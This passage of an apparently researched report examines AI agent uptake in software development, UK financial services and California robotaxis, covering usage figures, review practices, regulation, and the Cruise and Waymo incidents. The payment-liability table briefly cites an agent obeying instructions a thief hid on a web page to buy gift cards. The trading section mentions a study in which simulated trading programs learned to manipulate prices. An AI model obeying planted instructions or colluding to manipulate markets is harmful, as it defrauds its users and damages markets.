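OpenAI released Codex in April 2025. Johnston and colleagues report that its weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the total at more than 5 million in early June. In August the head of Codex claimed 20 million, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That total may cover more products than the June one. In July OpenAI began to announce joint figures for Codex and ChatGPT Work, and according to internal data obtained by the broadcaster CNBC, OpenAI's coding and work agents together had about 20 million users. The figures therefore don't establish that use of coding agents quadrupled over the summer.

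All these figures come from OpenAI, which employs four of the Johnston study's six authors and paid the other two as contractors. The study is still useful because it also reports unflattering numbers. Among people with personal accounts who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to 11 June, fewer than 1% had used Codex. Among users with business accounts the share was 17.3%, up from almost nothing in August 2025, as Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* points out. But those who use Codex use it heavily. It produced 63.3% of the text that business users generated with the two products.

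The fastest growth is among non-developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developers using Codex on personal accounts grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, from a very small base. In June, knowledge workers were still only about 20% of all users. They mostly make reports, spreadsheets and similar documents, which can't be checked by running tests.

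People are also giving Codex longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of users made at least one request in December 2025 that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. The share with a request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The estimates come from a random 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. They exclude business accounts, so they don't show what companies delegate. An AI model estimated the length of each task from the text of the request, whether or not Codex completed it. Someone who sends more requests is also more likely to send at least one long one, so part of the increase may reflect heavier use.

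Most public figures for Anthropic's Claude Code concern revenue. Huxiu reports annualised revenue of about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and more than $14 billion in June. Growth then slowed to 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August, according to the data firm TickerTrends, compared with 20.8% for Codex. Huxiu attributes the slowdown to most of the easily won developers already using the product, which would put Claude Code near the top of its S-curve.

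Later data make that doubtful. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, that carry an agent's mark. In the week of 23 November, about 1.9 million carried Claude Code's mark, 19% more than four weeks earlier and roughly a hundred times the weekly figure of 18,800 in December 2025. The count covers only public projects and misses work whose mark a developer has removed. Amplifying considers the Claude Code total its least certain pull-request total because it relies on matching a standard phrase, but matching errors are unlikely to explain growth this large.

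Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering gives firmer figures, but only for the company as a whole. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over the year to September, up from more than 950. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

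Researchers outside the vendors also find rapid uptake. *Agentic Much* (2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one by 21 February 2026. A follow-up study in June, summarised for Codex users in Vaughan's *Agentic Very Much* (2026), found a rate more than twice as high in newly created projects. Many of those projects belong to hobbyists, though, and adoption in companies' private code may differ.

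### A company that tried to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed uptake inside one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The firm did not limit developers' spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

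The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-created rose from almost zero to about 90% in this period. Output increased more slowly. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month after the announcement.

AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase, since other things changed at the company too. Because developers started using AI in different months, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using the tools, and most of the remaining gain came later, as their use accumulated. The announcement had little effect.

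The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they treat the company-wide rise in early 2026 as one that would have happened without the tools. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive people may use them more.

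The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so engineers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes also rose faster than the number of routine changes. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures do not measure how useful the additional code was.

He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for companies in general, because the company they studied had unlimited tool budgets, a lot of new code and managers who wanted AI to succeed. Uptake there went from marginal to almost universal in under a year, but output took several more months to catch up.

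### From code to finished software

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this using public GitHub data and Microsoft's internal records on more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They also applied the same method to coding tools without AI, to check that it did not produce gains where there should be none.

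The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work alone. Demirer and colleagues estimate how much a developer's output increases after adopting all three:

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
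| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of software | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI coding tools is 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that autonomous agents add nothing to the gain in releases, because they cannot release software themselves and the researchers calculated no effect for them. The 30% combines a 10% gain from autocomplete with 20% from interactive agents. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them.

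Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what this implies, let A be the amount of code that arrives for review and H the reviewers' effort, with both starting at 1. If the two count equally, the amount of finished work is

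Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling the code raises finished work by only 21%, and no amount of extra code can raise it by more than 26%. If agents have already increased the code tenfold, however, doubling the reviewers' effort almost doubles finished work. A company in this position gains far more from another reviewer than from another agent.

The equal weights are only an illustration. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where many agents work, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Releases may also contain more than they used to, in which case counting them understates the gain.

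### Review and token costs as limits

At the company in the He study, human review did not keep up with the growth in code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%.

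If pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the share with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, the number with a written comment rose about 1.7-fold. The number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer commented on roughly 10% more pull requests. He and colleagues similarly find that the typical reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Careful review per person hardly increased, and the company made up the difference with quick approvals and AI reviewers. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

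Human review still slowed AI-written code. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size.

Evidence from open-source projects is similar but more varied. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, a share unchanged since early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among the contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Agentic tools were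 not yet in use in early 2024, so some of this group's gap existed before them.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work. In Amplifying's sample of 268 agent pull requests merged in July and August, 56% had no human reviewer. People reviewed almost all the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent, but most of those from Codex and Devin were not reviewed by a person. No law requires review for only some of these products, so the difference must come from the teams that use them and the kinds of work they assign.

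Companies can therefore remove the limit set by review capacity by reviewing less, which costs little as long as the loss per error is small, as in the refund example.

Token costs are the other limit. Developers pay for AI models by the token, a unit of text that averages less than a word. At the company in the He study, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times, so the cost per pull request increased more than tenfold. For a developer who costs the company $15,000 a month, $856 adds less than 6%, and even a modest gain in output covers it. But another twentyfold rise would bring spending to about $17,000, more than the developer costs.

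Some users already face bills on that scale. *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said his firm's daily spending on Claude Code rose from under $1,000 to $6,000 within two weeks in early 2026. Patel thought this was cheap compared with skilled staff. A company with tighter margins might set a budget, and its uptake would then level off for a reason unrelated to regulation or risk.

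### Whether coding agents refute the slow-uptake prediction

The prediction fails in software if it is read as a general claim that companies take up agents slowly. Vendors' figures, academic counts of public projects, and the internal records of a company that had no hand in the analysis all suggest faster uptake. Early in 2026, when about 4% of public commits carried Claude Code's signature, Patel forecast that its share would pass 20% by the end of the year. Amplifying found signs of Claude Code in 17.5% of the public pull requests created on one day at the end of November. Commits and pull requests are different units, so this doesn't settle the forecast, but the forecast evidently wasn't wildly optimistic.

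The separate claim that rules and risk cause delay implies fast uptake in work where there are few rules and errors do little harm. Evidence from coding agents can't refute this claim, and can't confirm it without a comparison with work that has more rules and risk.

Johnston and colleagues provide part of such a comparison. Among business users of OpenAI's products, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their AI output with Codex in June 2026, compared with 1.9% for the average member of a legal team. Many of these people work for the same companies and could use the same models. Lawyers have professional duties that engineers do not, and a mistake in a contract can cost far more than a failed test. But Codex began as a tool for programmers, and legal work has no automatic check, so the gap would probably exist even without the risk of a lawsuit.

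OpenAI's legal staff are a useful test because they have much the same professional duties as other company lawyers. They hardly used Codex in January 2026. In early April it produced about 20% of the AI output of late-adopting departments such as legal and recruiting, and its share reached 75% within about a month. OpenAI had run training sessions, and its employees knew Codex well and could use it without limit. This suggests that much of the gap at other companies comes from cost, training and familiarity, which can change quickly. The figures are weak evidence about supervision because they don't show whether a lawyer checked every draft before it left the company. OpenAI's employees also have unusual reasons to use Codex, since the company sells it.

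Comparisons within software are also hard to interpret. At the company in the He study, AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Caution could explain the difference, because old code often runs the parts of a business that customers depend on. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and models may handle that technology better. He and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

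One company's use of coding agents contradicts the idea that companies will insist on close supervision whatever the stakes. As agents wrote more of its code, the company let people review less of it. On the evidence, that was a reasonable choice, because the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks.

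But these measures cover only faults that somebody notices quickly. He and colleagues point out that they miss incidents, undetected defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. A security hole may go unnoticed for years. If such faults prove common, companies are underestimating the loss per software error and will have to restore some of the review they have dropped.

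## Financial services: agents under rules that already exist

If rules and risk slow the uptake of AI agents anywhere, they should do so in finance. A bank can't treat an agent's mistakes as lightly as a software team can, because it may never recover money that an agent sends to the wrong account, and its regulator may ask which manager was responsible.

UK regulators have explained how existing law applies to agents and have surveyed the firms they supervise, which makes the UK a useful place to check. The fullest explanation is *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF brings together the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, and the regulators for data protection (ICO), competition and consumer law (CMA) and communications (Ofcom). It published the paper to encourage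 debate, not to set policy, and warns readers not to take it as a sign of what any member will do. But all four regulators agree in the paper that existing law covers agents and that a company remains responsible for what its agent does.

### The duties that reach a bank's agent

The FCA has no rules specifically for agents, so a firm's duties depend on what its agent does. For example, a bank might want an agent to deal with customers who have fallen behind on a loan by reading their accounts, proposing repayment plans and perhaps approving them.

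Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each main area of a bank has a responsible executive, whom the FCA can fine for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that an FCA official confirmed in October that this personal responsibility extends to AI systems. An executive who risks a fine may insist on human review even if the bank as a whole would do better without it.

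The bank may also have to validate the agent. The Bank of England expects larger banks to have their models checked by staff who did not build them, before use and regularly afterwards. This is harder when the bank rents the model from a developer, who may change it after the bank has tested it. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of the financial firms surveyed relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. For the most important outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts.

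The FCA's Consumer Duty requires the bank to deliver good outcomes for customers and avoid foreseeable harm. The bank would have to monitor what happened to people who accepted the agent's repayment plans, and identify any who were ill or in distress. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes one firm whose chatbot uses a regularly updated list of signs that a customer may need a human adviser. The FCA also found that some firms had launched automated services without enough testing.

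Until February 2026, UK data-protection law came close to banning fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* explains that the new rule allows them if the company provides safeguards. Less than two months after the change, the DRCF paper still described human supervision as necessary for such decisions. A cautious bank might therefore keep a person involved in every case. That person must be able to change the outcome, not just sign it off.

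These duties don't forbid the bank from letting an agent act alone, but they make errors more expensive and make it more work to show that the bank took enough care. In the refund example earlier, a higher cost per error led the company to add a reviewer long before it gave up the agent.

Some restrictions come from customers instead of regulators. Many large companies now have contract clauses that ban their suppliers from using agents at all, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). The law firm says these clauses have become almost standard and can stop a supplier from using an agent even for its own invoices. This is the firm's impression from its own practice, not a count of contracts.

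### Allianz's seven agents

In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo, which processes Australian claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoils during power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer, Laura, who loses AUD 250 worth of food in a storm.

Laura files an online claim for food that spoiled after a storm. A planner agent starts the process, and a cyber agent oversees data security. A coverage agent checks that her policy covers spoiled food, a weather agent confirms that there was a storm matching her claim, and a fraud agent looks for signs that the claim is false. A payout agent calculates the amount and reports it to the planner. An audit agent then reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions for a claims handler, who decides whether to pay.

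Nemo's seven agents finish in less than five minutes. The whole claim takes from a few hours to a day, compared with several days before Nemo, so most of the remaining delay is presumably the wait for a person. Nemo is a multi-agent system, but Allianz describes an almost fixed sequence, so some of the agents may be closer to steps in an ordinary program.

No law seems to require a human handler to decide payouts. Allianz cites none, and one of its executives says that "by design, payout decisions are never automated". Since 2022, Australian law has required insurers to handle claims efficiently, honestly and fairly. That duty covers Nemo but doesn't require a person to approve each payment.

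In Germany, by contrast, Allianz processed 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in 2025 without any human involvement, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. EU data-protection law restricts automated decisions, and Australia has no equivalent restriction. German law does let insurers automate a decision to grant a claim. Still, Allianz automates more in the country with the stricter law, so the law can't be why Nemo still has a person involved. More likely reasons are that Nemo was Allianz's first system of this type and that checking a vet's invoice is a more predictable task.

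Allianz's more recent account of Nemo mentions human decisions mainly for possible rejections, which go to experienced handlers. Suncorp, another Australian insurer, also plans to require human review of claims that its agents would reject, according to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*.

Insurers might care more about rejections than approvals, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose Nemo wrongly approves 1% of claims, each worth no more than AUD 500. Those mistakes would cost at most AUD 5 per claim, averaged over all claims. If a handler costs AUD 60 an hour and spends five minutes on each claim, the review also costs AUD 5 per claim. Reviewing approvals would therefore at best break even, and only if the handler caught every mistake. A wrong rejection could cost much more than the claim is worth, because the customer may complain or leave, and repeated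 wrong rejections may attract the regulator.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

A customer who pays by card has normally seen the price and the seller. If a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes for under £100, the agent later chooses the shop, the shoes and the price, and the customer may see none of them before the payment.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, but the customer can bear the loss if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent, for example with a password. The table applies these rules to three mistakes, though a court might read them differently.

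| What the agent does | Did the customer authorise it? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shoes in the wrong size for £90 | Probably | The customer, unless they can return the shoes or claim against the agent's provider |
| Spends £150 | Unclear, because the bank may never have seen the £100 limit | The customer, the bank or the agent's provider |
| Follows instructions that a thief has hidden on a web page, and buys gift cards | Probably not, though the agent used the customer's real login details | The bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent in sharing them |

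The agent's provider also has duties. The DRCF paper notes that the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital services to be fit for purpose and their contract terms to be fair. The customer would still have to show that the agent was at fault, rather than the shop or an unclear instruction.

American law is less clear. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, protects consumers against unauthorised payments. But it generally excludes payments by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or access code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. It isn't clear whether an agent counts as such a person. *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, Clemens's article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants fewer barriers to AI, argues that the rule would leave consumers without their usual rights if an agent ordered the wrong item or paid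 an obviously mistyped price. Credit cards come under a different rule with its own dispute rights, so a consumer's protection might depend on which type of card the agent used.

In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation E, asked who may act as a consumer's "representative". It asked because it was considering changes to its rule on personal financial data, so an answer would not settle who pays when an agent makes a wrong purchase. As of early 2026, according to Clemens, neither Congress nor the executive branch had proposed updating the older rules for agents that buy things. The Securities and Exchange Commission had also given little guidance to companies that use agents for purchasing. Executives of public companies must personally certify their companies' financial controls, and it is unclear whether the limits programmed into an agent would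 count as such a control.

Technology could settle some of these disputes. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, the customer digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy and under what conditions. If the bank could check the £100 limit, it could refuse the £150 payment. The record would not help with the wrong shoe size and would stop the thief only if the gift cards fell outside its terms.

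By late 2026 several large companies sold AI agents to consumers. *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (Von Thun, 2026) lists products from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft, and describes agents that buy products and make reservations for their users. Von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, worries more about these companies' power than about agents making wrong purchases.

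In October, the UK DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to personal agents, and in November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects of the firms that sell them. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, according to Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026). The FCA is working on a framework that covers how to identify an agent, what authority a customer has given it and who is accountable for its actions. The FCA isn't asking for new powers, and its *Mills Review* warned against rushing to write rules.

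Consumer distrust may slow agent payments as much as the law does. In a survey cited by Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% to place an order. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. A guaranteed refund might make people more willing to try one, though banks or agent providers might have to pay for it.

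### Widespread use, little autonomy

The best evidence on uptake is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The trend is only approximate because the regulators changed both the group of firms and the scope of the questions.

Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most of these agents recommend actions, which people then decide on and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Including planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to initiate payments, approve outcomes for customers or execute trades. The survey was voluntary and stayed open until the end of July (Whittaker, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). Firms that are proud of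 their AI may therefore have been more likely to answer, and few could have changed their plans in response to that summer's agent security incidents before it closed.

Another survey seems to contradict the 2% figure, probably because the two use different definitions of autonomy. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. An agent that files a support ticket without asking has some autonomy, but few people would call it broad.

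Finance also appears to be ahead of other sectors, though not by much. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI, compared with 16% across the economy. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve*, published in August 2026, reports that 95% of large American financial firms used new AI tools widely in data and technology work, compared with just over 80% in healthcare and in media. But PYMNTS surveyed only 60 executives across the three sectors. If a third came from each, the gap is about three firms. The figures also cover generative AI generally, so they are weak evidence about agents.

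The same survey found that firms in all three sectors were mostly still exploring new AI for risk and compliance, as the slow-uptake prediction suggests. They were also still exploring it for supply chains, where fewer rules govern how a company makes decisions, so something other than regulation must be slowing at least some of this work.

Contrary to the prediction, the UK financial firms that answered the survey have not been slow to adopt agents. They do seem slow to give agents autonomy, but it is harder to show that rules are the cause.

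Financial firms give several other reasons for adopting AI slowly. In a PwC survey of more than 1,000 senior executives, 41% called poor or scattered data the biggest barrier to wider use of AI among their staff, and 77% said most of their AI investments had not yet produced measurable returns, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026). Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* names data, skills and old computer systems as the main constraints, though 69% of firms also made clearer regulatory guidance a top priority. UK firms told the Bank of England and the FCA that information security, operational resilience and limited transparency held them back. A careful bank would worry about these risks anyway, but regulators also require banks to manage them, so the answers don't show whether regulation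 or the risks themselves held firms back.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a *Financial Times* report. Yet financial firms have for decades used conventional algorithms that trade without a person approving each transaction. UK rules allow this if the firm tests the software, limits what it can do and can shut it down at once, so regulation doesn't rule out autonomy in trading. Firms may trust conventional algorithms more than AI agents because they can test them more thoroughly. They may also fear how agents will affect one another. The same article describes a Wharton study in which simulated trading programs came to manipulate prices without communicating.

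The UK's change to data-protection law may eventually offer a more direct test. By the end of July 2026, firms had been free for nearly six months to automate more decisions about customers, but few had given agents more autonomy. They still named data protection as their largest regulatory burden, ahead of international rules such as the EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The old rule may not have been what stopped them, or they may have been waiting for the ICO's final guidance on the new one. The next survey could help to separate these explanations, because the change affects decisions about individuals, such as loans and insurance claims, but not trading. If agents gain autonomy in lending and claims but not in trading, the old rule was probably holding firms back.

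## Robotaxis: an autonomous service that needs a permit

A UK bank can deploy an agent without asking its regulator first, but a company in California needs permits from two state agencies before it can charge for rides in robotaxis, or driverless taxis. Robotaxis have carried paying passengers since 2020, and California publishes data on their rides, miles and collisions every quarter. No other licensed autonomous commercial service has such a long public record.

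The comparison between robotaxis and software agents has limits. An agent's wrong refund costs money, but a driving error can kill a pedestrian who never chose to use the product. A software company can sell an agent everywhere on the same day, while a robotaxi company needs cars, depots, maps and often permission in each new area. The company that develops the driving software also usually runs the fleet. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, therefore knows its cars' error rate and answers for their crashes, whereas a bank that rents a model may not know how often it fails. The danger and the permits should make robotaxis spread more slowly than software agents, though clear responsibility should make them easier to supervise.

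### California's permit stages

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the road. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies such as Uber, decides whether the car may carry passengers and whether the company may charge them. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2018), the DMV has allowed tests with a driver since September 2014, and its permits for driverless testing and for public use became available in April 2018. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* dates the commission's first programmes, with free rides only, to 2018, and those with fares to November 2020. Together the two agencies' permits form four steps:

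| What the company may do | DMV permit | CPUC permit |
|---|---|---|
| Carry passengers free, with a safety driver | Testing with a driver | Drivered pilot |
| Carry passengers free, with nobody at the wheel | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot |
| Charge fares, with a safety driver | Deployment | Drivered deployment |
| Charge fares, with nobody at the wheel | Deployment | Driverless deployment |

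A company that wants to carry passengers without a driver must also give the CPUC a plan for protecting them.

The first permits were narrow. In June 2022 the CPUC let Cruise, a San Francisco company, charge for driverless rides in 30 cars, on selected streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and never in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 it allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The city had wanted the CPUC to set safety requirements before it let the services expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), but the state had the authority to decide.

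Rules that California's DMV approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A newcomer with ten cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would finish each phase in 50 days. The company also has to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Writing the safety case and waiting for the DMV to accept it could easily take longer than the driving.

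### How Cruise lost its permits

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mapping error kept it from detecting this.

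The next morning Cruise briefed the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. By then more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then let the officials ask questions. Connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Executives were focused on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision.

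The DMV gives a different account. According to California DMV (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel's forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown. The firm found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive anyone, though it interviewed Cruise's employees and contractors but none of the regulators.

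Cruise left the dragging out of the written report it sent to NHTSA that afternoon, which a bad connection doesn't explain. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission, even in another report it filed ten days after the accident. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false record to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

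On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public use. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, two about the car's behaviour and two about what Cruise had failed to disclose. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it chose to stop all its driving across the country, including in states where it still had permission to operate. The chief executive left, as did nine others, including senior legal and safety staff.

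Cruise's fines totaled about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that GM had invested in the company. Cruise paid $500,000 in the criminal case, and the CPUC's penalty was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). KTVU's *Cruise fined $1.5M for not fully reporting crashes involving AV robotaxis* reports the additional NHTSA fine. The delay cost GM more than the fines, because it had to keep funding a taxi company that could not carry passengers.

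GM executives insisted for more than a year that Cruise would return to the streets (Mathews, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, 2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxis, blaming the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). The DMV's suspension of the service had added to the time Cruise needed, so the effect of regulation is hard to separate from GM's commercial reasons.

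### Waymo's growth, recalls and freeway ban

In the summer of 2023 Cruise and Waymo each reported roughly 10,000 rides a week. Waymo was selling about 50,000 by May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays figures from TechCrunch. That tenfold growth in about two years means rides doubled roughly every seven months. Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026 (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) and 15 by December. Its fleet grew from more than 3,800 cars in June (Dent 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*) to 4,488 in November (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), which is still about a third of the number of yellow cabs New York City licenses.

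The regulator's figures for California show slower growth than the national figures, which imply that rides more than tripled each year. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. In the third quarter, rides in California fell 3% from the previous quarter while the cars drove 18% more miles, nearly half of them empty. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars preparing for new areas. Whatever the reason, Waymo had more cars on the road than it could fill, so a limit on the fleet did not hold back its rides.

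Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides. Narayanan and Kapoor favour a similar division of work between people and software agents.

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo chose that comparison, but the CPUC's data are also favorable. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest of the seven quarters the CPUC has published in this format. That rate is higher than the injury-crash rate because the CPUC counts any contact, however minor.

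Robotaxis can be safe on average and still fail seriously in particular situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law near school buses, including one in which a student was crossing the street. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars through a software update, which allowed them to stay in service. But most of the violations that NHTSA knows of happened after Waymo had finished the update, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA is also investigating a crash in January 2026 in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

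Much the same happened with roadworks. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 and issued a recall in June, after its cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. It returned to freeways at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV then barred Waymo from California's freeways, as Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. In response, Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide. It issued another recall but had not finished a fix by 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

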